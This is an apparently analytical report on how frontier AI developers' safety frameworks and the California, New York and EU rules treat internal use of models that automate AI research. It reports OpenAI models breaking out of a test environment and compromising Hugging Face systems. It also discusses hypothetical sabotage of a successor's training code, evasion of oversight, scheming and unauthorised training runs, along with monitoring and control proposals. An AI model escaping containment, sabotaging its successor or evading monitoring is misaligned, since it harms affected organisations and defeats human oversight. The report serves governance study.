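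Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. A higher detectability score means the hazard is *harder* to detect. Suppose M is certain to accelerate research (4), the effect is permanent (2) but gradual (0.5), and everyone can see it (0.5) and knows where it is happening (0.5). The score is 4 × 2.5 × 1 = 10. NVIDIA's example of a model that can spread disinformation starts at 49. The formula gives low scores to hazards that leave people time to notice and respond, so even a permanent acceleration of research scores low.

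NVIDIA would probably never calculate that score anyway, because it lists only four hazards for frontier models: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It does suggest some controls that would limit an automated researcher, such as preventing a model from setting its own sub-goals or working on very long tasks. These controls are optional, since engineering teams choose which ones to use.

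NVIDIA also has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and gives its risk teams authority to intervene in development timelines, but it does not specify when they must do so. It mentions deleting a model as a last resort, which would end internal use completely, but it commits only to considering deletion.

The framework's definition of a frontier model may matter more than any of these clauses. A model qualifies only if it exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models in existence, and NVIDIA wrote that it had no such model in development. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition to build open "frontier-level" models, starting with one trained on NVIDIA's cloud service. A model that only matched the best existing ones would not meet the framework's definition. None of the eight companies that initially joined NVIDIA, including Mistral AI and Thinking Machines Lab,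 was on METR's list of developers with frameworks. NVIDIA does not appear to have revised its framework since August 2025.

### Cohere's customers

Cohere (2025), a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, published version 1.0 of its framework in February 2025 and seems not to have updated it since. The framework divides the risks from a model's capabilities into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be for a business customer. For example, it rates the use of Cohere's models to write malware as unlikely, because employers usually control what staff do with company software, and discrimination in summaries of job applications as highly likely.

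Cohere recognises that the same model would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot. By that logic, Cohere would also need to assess use by its own researchers separately, but its worked examples involve only customers. The example closest to internal use is a model that introduces insecure code into a customer's software. If M did the same to the code that trains N, the flaw could affect every customer who later used N.

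Cohere restricts internal access to unreleased weights more tightly than access to its other systems, but authorised researchers could still use unreleased models. METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework.

### Shanghai's red and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, is closer to OpenAI's and Meta's approach. It uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks. If a model crosses a red line, the framework calls for suspending development, deployment or both.

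*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) applied these lines to leading models in July 2025. It assessed seven areas of risk, including "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". No model it tested crossed the yellow line for automated research, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The result for automated research is now well out of date because models have improved greatly since.

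The word "uncontrolled" suggests that the main concern is research outside human control, so an M that follows instructions might not count. A suspension also might not stop staff from using M.

A research institute's framework does not commit China's AI companies to anything. METR's December 2025 list includes no framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu or Moonshot. METR could have missed a document available only in Chinese, and any of these companies could have published a framework since, so some of them may have had one by late 2026.

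### Developers that METR did not list

Unlike the other three, Zhipu had promised a framework by signing the Seoul commitments. Twenty companies had signed by December 2025, and METR listed frameworks from twelve of them. It listed none from Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.ai, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM or Samsung Electronics.

METR noted in its March 2025 edition that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents. Six other signers, three of them Chinese, had no known framework at the end of 2025, though some may have published one in 2026.

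### Which developers mention self-improvement

Of the ten developers with frameworks other than Anthropic and Google DeepMind, five have set a threshold for AI self-improvement: OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic. Company size does not explain the difference, since Magic is a start-up and NVIDIA, which has not set a threshold, is one of the most valuable companies in the world.

The method of assessment explains more. All five set thresholds for what a model can do. NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver assess risk largely through products, customers or services, and none has a threshold for self-improvement. A model that only the company's researchers use has no customers and may never become a product, so this method can easily miss it.

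G42 and xAI are harder to explain this way. G42 does set capability thresholds, but none for research, and xAI tests its models' research ability without setting a threshold for it.

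## What California and European Union rules require on internal use

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law requires them to explain how they handle risks from internal use, but it never requires them to stop using a model. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a halt, because companies that sign it agree to develop, sell or use a model only if the risk is acceptable. However, EU law may not apply to a model used only inside the company.

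### What SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because the definition includes companies that are still training such a model, the law can apply well before the model's release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

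A large frontier developer has three duties that mention internal use:

- In its framework, it must describe how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk. The default is every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule.

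The first two duties require developers to explain their approach, but that approach can be weak. According to a California Assembly legislative analysis (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The statute also leaves "extensively" undefined, so use by a small team might not count. xAI's promise of a review before "extensive rollout" has the same gap.

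SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. This removes an ambiguity found in many frameworks, but it also means that a model used only by staff never triggers the public report required when a company deploys a new model. That report must summarise the company's risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. For a model used only internally, the summaries sent to the state may be the only information the company regularly shares with outsiders.

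The public can't read those summaries. The law exempts them from California's Public Records Act and requires the Office to limit access to officials with a specific need to know. From 2027 the Office must publish an annual report on safety incidents, but not on the summaries.

Three months is also a long time when AI is automating research. At the fivefold acceleration in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, a company could build about three generations of models between summaries.

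### When automated research is a "catastrophic risk"

The duties cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

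Speeding up AI research is not on that list. Suppose model M, the hypothetical automated researcher, builds its successor, N, in a month. The developer would have to treat this as a catastrophic risk only if it could foresee a disaster of a listed kind, such as N escaping because of a flaw M had planted in it. The definition includes risks from "development" and "use", so the law covers M's work inside the company. But a developer that trusted M could conclude that the risk was too small to count, however fast the work went.

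### Penalties, but no order to stop

SB 53 does not require companies to halt development, internal use or release. However, a company must comply with its own framework, which gives some legal force to any halt it has promised. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

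SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Employees who work on the risk of safety incidents can report dangers to the attorney general, and their company may not retaliate against them. This protection matters most for internal use because outsiders can't observe it.

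It is less clear which document a company has to obey. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets its legal obligations. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which seems broad enough to include both. If OpenAI broke its promise to halt, though, it could argue that only the Frontier Governance Framework counts as its framework under SB 53.

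The compliance duty also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because it is easier to show that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it took more than "acceptable" risk. Since the law took effect, xAI has removed its numerical criteria and Meta has removed its promise to "stop". The penalties are too small to be a strong motive, and both companies may have had other reasons, but it would have been easier for companies to retain precise promises if California had required everyone to make them.

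In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from using a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, with exceptions for training and evaluating the model. Newsom vetoed the bill. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53. SB 1047 could have made the developer's decision to let M build N illegal in itself, whereas SB 53 requires the developer only to describe and summarise it.

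### Acceptable risk under the EU Code

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act has no revenue test. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains.

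Commitment 4 of the safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, is the part that most resembles a halt clause. Signatories commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk and applying them when deciding whether to develop a model, put it on the market or use it. They may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. For M, this covers all three activities that a halt clause could stop, whatever M's level of capability.

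Each signatory writes its own criteria, so the commitment is weaker than it looks. The responses it lists for unacceptable risk also mostly concern the market. A company might withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, or add safeguards and assess the risk again, but it could do all of this while its researchers kept using M.

The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists automated AI research separately, among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk. It also mentions models that autonomously create or improve other AI models as a possible cause of loss of control. A signatory therefore has to consider M's research ability, which is more than SB 53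 explicitly requires. But to find M's work unacceptable, the signatory would have to connect that work to a systemic risk such as loss of control.

The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published that August includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show its compliance with the AI Act in another way. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Large companies therefore risk far larger penalties under the Act than under California's law.

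### Whether the AI Act reaches a model that stays inside

The AI Act is mainly a law about products, and its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission likewise describes the Code's purpose as ensuring that models "placed on the European market are safe and transparent". On this view, a company that kept M for its own researchers and never sold it anywhere would have no duties to the Commission for M, although it would have duties for N if it sold N.

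Recital 97 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, supports both sides. It states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It also excludes models used before sale only for research, development and prototyping. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

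M is a borderline case. Its developer could call M's work research. A regulator could answer that M is essential to a product because it writes the training code for N, a model that Europeans will use. The regulator's argument seems stronger to me if N is on sale, but it is much weaker if the company keeps N internal too.

Even if the Act covers M, the Commission's strongest remedies are to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and none of these would affect a model that was never on sale. The Code is therefore most useful for a model that a company both sells and uses for its own research.

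### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds little on internal use. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53.

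The final act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Its rules on internal use appear to follow California's, so a developer would again have to explain its approach to internal use but would not have to stop it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a third in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

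### Which framework wording follows the law

Several phrases in the latest frameworks closely match these rules.

| Rule | Matching text in a framework |
|---|---|
| SB 53: deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" | xAI, December 2025: a review for internal use "before extensive rollout" |
| SB 53: a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | xAI, December 2025: "oversight evasion"; OpenAI, May 2026: internal models covered for risks from circumventing oversight |
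| SB 53: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | OpenAI, May 2026: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| SB 53: summaries of assessments of risk "resulting from internal use" | Meta, April 2026: an internal-use risk report for "relevant authorities" |
| EU Code: "the development, the making available on the market, and/or the use" | xAI, June 2026: develop, market or use a model only if the risks are acceptable |
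| EU Code: four named systemic risks | OpenAI, May 2026, and xAI, June 2026: the same four |

The timing of xAI's revisions is also consistent with the wording coming from the California and EU rules. xAI mentioned internal use in its draft of February 2025, dropped it in August, and restored it on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. It adopted the EU wording on 30 June 2026, about a month before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. OpenAI and xAI both stated that they wrote these documents with legal requirements in mind, so there is little doubt that the phrases came from those rules.

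Some companies wrote about internal use before SB 53 contained its framework rules, so the law was not their only reason for doing so. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already covered "significant agents deployed only internally" and required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of some models. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* dates the addition of SB 53's framework rules to 9 July 2025, twelve weeks after OpenAI's publication. Meta's and xAI's first texts, from February 2025, also mentioned internal deployment, as did Magic's in 2024.

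Company frameworks and government rules influenced each other, so these early texts are imperfect evidence of company initiative. California's legislature had debated limits on internal use in SB 1047 in 2024, and drafts of the EU Code had been circulating since November of that year. Companies could have been preparing for regulation they expected. But no law in force required what they wrote, and California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily.

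Later revisions show that the law has had limited effect. Microsoft's February 2026 revision refers to both the AI Act and SB 53 but adds no condition on staff use. Amazon appears not to have revised its framework since SB 53 passed, and its 2025 text doesn't describe how it manages risk from internal use. SB 53 requires that description if Amazon has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though Amazon may have published it elsewhere. Naver rewrote its framework around services and borrowed a category from South Korea's AI Basic Act, which suggests that companies follow whichever law applies to them, even when it draws their attention away from internal use.

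The law probably explains most of the new vocabulary and reporting duties of 2026, but not the original idea of covering internal use. Some of the firmest conditions were voluntary. For example, xAI called for adequate safeguards before broad internal deployment in its February 2025 draft, but promised only a review in the sentence it wrote for SB 53.

### The Hugging Face breach and the reporting threshold

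SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The rule could have had its first major use in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. But the state decided that the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

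This is because the definition counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but it requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk and excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. An automated researcher could therefore escape from its cluster and break into another company without anyone being required to report it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

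### The Midas Project's complaint

The most specific allegation under SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four risks, including loss of control. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

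OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. This only partly answers the complaint, because OpenAI did assess these models under the Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI could also argue that it had called most of the tiers exploratory, but it had still promised to assign them.

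The complaint concerns released models, but it matters for internal use because OpenAI treats self-improvement as a source of loss of control. A published tier would have given outsiders some idea of how close OpenAI's models were to working on their successors without reliable supervision. If a court found three violations, the penalties would total at most $3 million.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

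California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. At the end of September his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, which it announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by withholding the full list of incidents it knew about.

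Coverage of the case centres on legal grounds other than SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. These claims could be more useful than SB 53 against dangerous internal work because they concern how OpenAI ran its tests, regardless of what its framework said. The court has not yet ruled on them, and a nuisance claim is easier to make after a model has attacked someone than while the model is being used out of public view to train its successor.

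As of early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53, and no summary of an internal-use assessment appears to be public. The European Commission does not appear to have announced a fine under its new powers either.

### Proposals to cap self-improvement

California may soon regulate automated research directly. In September, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for independent AI auditors and verification organisations, and then convened a group of experts through the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Their advice informed a state report in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap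 "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement.

A cap on use would fill the largest gap in SB 53. But the governor's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". M does most but not all of its developer's research, so a company could stay below the cap by keeping a few people involved, much as it could stay below Amazon's threshold. The report's separate call for transparency about automated research would be more likely to cover M. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice, also concludes that California still has to respond to the possibility of fully automated AI research.

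*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A licence required only for release would not, by itself, stop a company from using an unreleased model to build another.

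## What outside reviewers found about internal use

Three outside groups, SaferAI, METR and the Future of Life Institute, have compared the frameworks of many developers. SaferAI and METR looked at what companies had promised, and SaferAI found few firm commitments to halt development. The Future of Life Institute also asked companies what testing they did before their staff began using a model widely. OpenAI answered that outside testers finished examining GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun.

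### Three ways to compare frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, produced the most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Each criterion had seven possible scores, from 0% for a framework that did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises. Two researchers proposed the scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

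The median framework scored 18%, and the highest scores were 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. The scores are low partly because SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. A fairer comparison is its "peer ceiling", the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. That score is 51%, so a typical developer could almost triple its score by copying what its competitors have already written.

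In the December 2025 comparison described earlier, METR recorded whether each framework contained a given element and quoted the relevant passage, but did not rate how strong the passage was.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than documents. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including test results, incidents and survey answers. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies in six areas.

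The table shows the results for the ten developers other than Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Developer | SaferAI score | Condition for halting development (METR) | Condition for halting deployment (METR) | Covers automated AI research (METR) | Future of Life Institute grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | No | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
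| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | No | Yes | Yes | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | No | Yes | No | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Yes | No | No | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No | Not graded |

Across all twelve frameworks, METR's three columns have eight, nine and six "Yes" entries. Of the ten developers in the table, only OpenAI, Microsoft and Magic both listed automated research as a risk and set a condition for halting development. G42, Meta and NVIDIA set such a condition but did not list automated research, while Amazon listed it but promised only to withhold deployment.

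G42's third place among all twelve developers needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

SaferAI and METR both reviewed safety frameworks that several companies, including Meta and xAI, have since replaced. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Where SaferAI and METR disagree about halting

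One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company would pause development if its safeguards fell short. OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight developers got 25% or less. OpenAI lost marks because it did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use, and Meta lost marks because its 2025 threshold required a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

xAI's 50% is hard to justify. It rests on the clause under which xAI "may" temporarily shut down a dangerous system, which is the kind of wording that SaferAI says it marks down. METR did not count xAI among the developers with a condition for halting development at all. METR's reading is better, since shutting down a running system does not stop the company from training another. Microsoft, meanwhile, wrote "we will pause development and deployment" and scored no more than 25%.

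METR's method has the opposite weakness, because it gives NVIDIA's "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" the same "yes" as OpenAI's promise to halt at a defined level. Neither review covers the most important question about model M, the hypothetical automated researcher, which is whether a company's staff may use it to build N. SaferAI's criterion covers development, and METR's two elements cover development and deployment, so a company could do well on all of them and still allow that use.

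### Weak evidence that a model is safe to use

SaferAI found that the weakest of the measures companies promise for treating risks were those against loss of control, which it calls assurance processes. These are methods for showing that a model is safe even if it is capable of harm. The median score was 6%, and nine of the twelve developers scored 10% or less. Most described research they hoped to do rather than measures they would take.

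OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, largely because of its five claims about why a capable model would not cause severe harm. Stelling and colleagues treated the claims as goals because OpenAI does not say how much evidence would establish them. Eight developers scored zero on specifying a standard for such evidence.

This gap is especially serious for internal use. A company that lets M write N's training code needs good evidence that M will not sabotage the work. Security against theft does not provide that evidence, but many frameworks describe such security in much more detail. Amazon, for example, scored highest on security measures, at 74%, because its framework has nearly three pages on encryption and similar controls.

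### Missing change logs

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a published change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient.

xAI is a good example. Its February 2025 draft contained capability thresholds that the August version lacked. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. This looks suspicious, although the draft's numbers were only examples and did not apply to Grok 4. A sentence from xAI about why it removed the thresholds could have settled the matter. A log without reasons, like Meta's entry on its Critical level, is not much better.

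### Testing before or after staff use a model

The Future of Life Institute's survey has three questions on internal deployment. It asks whether outside safety tests took place before or after broad internal deployment, which it defines as many teams having access to a model for normal use.

OpenAI answered "after" and Meta answered "before". The main text of the index wrongly describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose this, although Meta's answer is in the appendix. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, had not commissioned any outside tests before release. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not return the survey. The survey did not cover Microsoft, Amazon or the smaller developers with frameworks.

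The outside testers OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5 looked at deception, biology and hacking. OpenAI also named METR for automated research and loss of control, but added that METR had not tested GPT-5.5 directly. The outside tests therefore did not cover automated research, the ability that matters most for internal use. They also came too late to affect the decision to let staff use the model. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI's November rules now require a safety review at that point, but the company carries out the review itself.

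Meta's answer is better, although it did not let Apollo Research's tests of Muse Spark affect the model's rating.

The survey also covers what a company requires before broad internal use. Z.ai reported formal requirements, less strict than those for release, that cover automated AI research and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. It also reported logging all internal use and monitoring it live. Z.ai has published no framework, so a review of published documents would have missed these practices. But nobody outside the company has confirmed its answers. In 2025, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had examined its models for scheming and hacking before broad internal use, and that it restricted access to helpful-only versions, but neither claim appears in its 2026 answers.

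xAI did answer the survey in summer 2025. It had no formal requirements for internal deployment, though it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. Its framework at the time was the February draft, which called for "adequate safeguards" before broad internal deployment. Because the draft covered only future models, xAI was not necessarily breaking a promise. But anyone who had read the draft would have expected more.

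### The 2026 grades

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C, Meta's rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F. The panel graded their safety frameworks C+, C- and D, respectively. They did worst in "existential safety", the area that includes monitoring and control of models used internally, where OpenAI received a D+ and Meta and xAI each received an F.

The reviewers particularly criticized OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

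Some of the criticism is already out of date. The panel faulted xAI for having no test results on automated AI research, for example, but the company published such results with Grok 4.5 in July.

### What reviewers want companies to do

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed a system for governing internal deployment. They drew on the rules for handling dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which restrict what people can do with a substance before it reaches the market. Their proposal has five parts:

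- Companies would extend their frameworks to internal deployment and test a model for scheming before staff use it.
- Written policies would determine who may use the model and for what, with wider access for people who need it.
- An Internal Deployment Team would monitor use, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions.
- Selected staff and government agencies would receive a system card before internal deployment.
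- Companies and governments would prepare joint emergency plans.

The proposal would fill most of the gaps in the frameworks. Developers would have to finish the tests and the system card before staff used the model (M), and the usage policy could forbid M from working on N even if M were safe for other tasks. The proposal's weak point is the board, whose effectiveness would depend on its independence from the executives who want to use M.

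Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked for less in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Their recommendations, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, are linked to two thresholds.

A company reaches the first threshold when agents automate most of its research and engineering, meaning that it would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its researchers and software engineers. By then, it should understand every safety-critical detail of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

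The second threshold is a model that could help AI reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the computing power leading developers use for training. By that point, the company should promptly tell its government about catastrophic risks from automated research, including risks from models it uses only internally. It should also be able to protect its software from the best-resourced attackers and from its own models.

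OpenAI may already have crossed the first threshold. According to its September 2026 figure, its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Without the agents, it would keep a quarter of its research labour. If it instead laid off half its people, it would keep at least half, even if the agents' output also halved. Giving up the agents would be the greater loss as long as a day of their work was worth more than a third of a human day.

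Clymer and colleagues warned that most safety practices take over two years to prepare. OpenAI published its figure 17 months later, so even a company that started preparing when the warning came out might not have been ready.

These minimum measures would not require a company to stop using M. The thresholds are "communication tools, not triggers for action", and the measures closest to a halt are limiting an agent's access after suspicious behaviour and, if necessary, shutting it down. If M showed no such behaviour, the company could keep using it to build N while monitoring it.

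### The 2026 proposals for reports and inspections

More recent proposals focus on finding out what companies do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari and Guest, 2026) sets out a common standard for the reports on internal use expected under the California, New York and EU rules, so that a company could write one report for all three. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose specific information about the models they use for AI research and other sensitive tasks.

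Reports still depend on the company's honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims. The audits would also cover systems that the developer uses only internally.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, including to internal systems, staff and documents. It calls for the assessments to begin now and to cover at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. OpenAI's November agreement with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups is an arrangement of this kind.

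Embedded evaluators could have told the public much earlier that OpenAI's outside tests came after broad internal use. But the three subjects don't include how much a model speeds up research. An evaluator could find a model well monitored, properly restricted and aligned while it was producing a new generation of models every month. The pace of research would be worth adding, because someone inside the company could compare teams that use the model with teams that don't.

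### What a score can show about conduct

A score for a document can show whether a company has made a promise that outsiders could hold it to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such scores don't reveal whether the company keeps the promise or does more than it has written down.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that its halt clause did not mention, so it acted more strictly than its framework required. But a year after publishing version 2 of the framework, it told the Future of Life Institute that implementation was still "in progress". Meta described its framework as "substantially implemented".

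SaferAI also scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it would work. Naver got 90% for the frequency of model testing it promised, although it never said what test result would count as dangerous and has since dropped the promise.

Rankings also depend on what each reviewer assesses. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers a company's research and other practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had written a relatively detailed framework but did less of the other work that AI Lab Watch scores.

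The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply with their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists. It also cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a company's staff work safely, though a low score is a good reason to doubt that the company has bound itself to do anything.

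### The case for flexible wording

Developers have reasonable arguments for avoiding rigid promises, including that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing. A precise number based on a bad test can be worse than a judgment. For example, xAI's limit on dishonesty was precise but had almost nothing to do with whether a model could escape control.

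Fixed rules also become outdated quickly, as Magic's coding-test trigger did within a year. If such a rule required a halt, it could stop work on a fairly harmless model, and the company would be under pressure to abandon the whole framework.

These arguments justify flexible thresholds much better than flexible responses. A company may find it difficult to say how good at research a model must be before it is dangerous, but it can easily say who can order a halt, whether "deployment" includes use by staff, and whether it "will" or "may" stop once it has decided that the risk is too high. It could leave the threshold to expert judgment and still make a firm promise about what it will do when a model crosses it. It could also update its tests every few months, provided it published the old and new versions with its reasons for the changes.

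Outside audits are another way to allow flexibility. Stelling and colleagues accept that auditors can hold a company to account by checking what it does, even if it has made no firm public commitments. This would suit a developer whose methods change too fast for published rules. But the auditors would still need a standard to judge against, and a company that had promised only "acceptable" risk could decide for them what counts as acceptable.

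### Stopping alone

The most difficult argument is that a careful developer that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. Automated research makes this worse. If one company halted for six months while a rival worked at five times the 2024 pace, the halted company would fall behind by 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace. It would also lose access to the best models for its own safety research, and perhaps its influence over other companies and governments.

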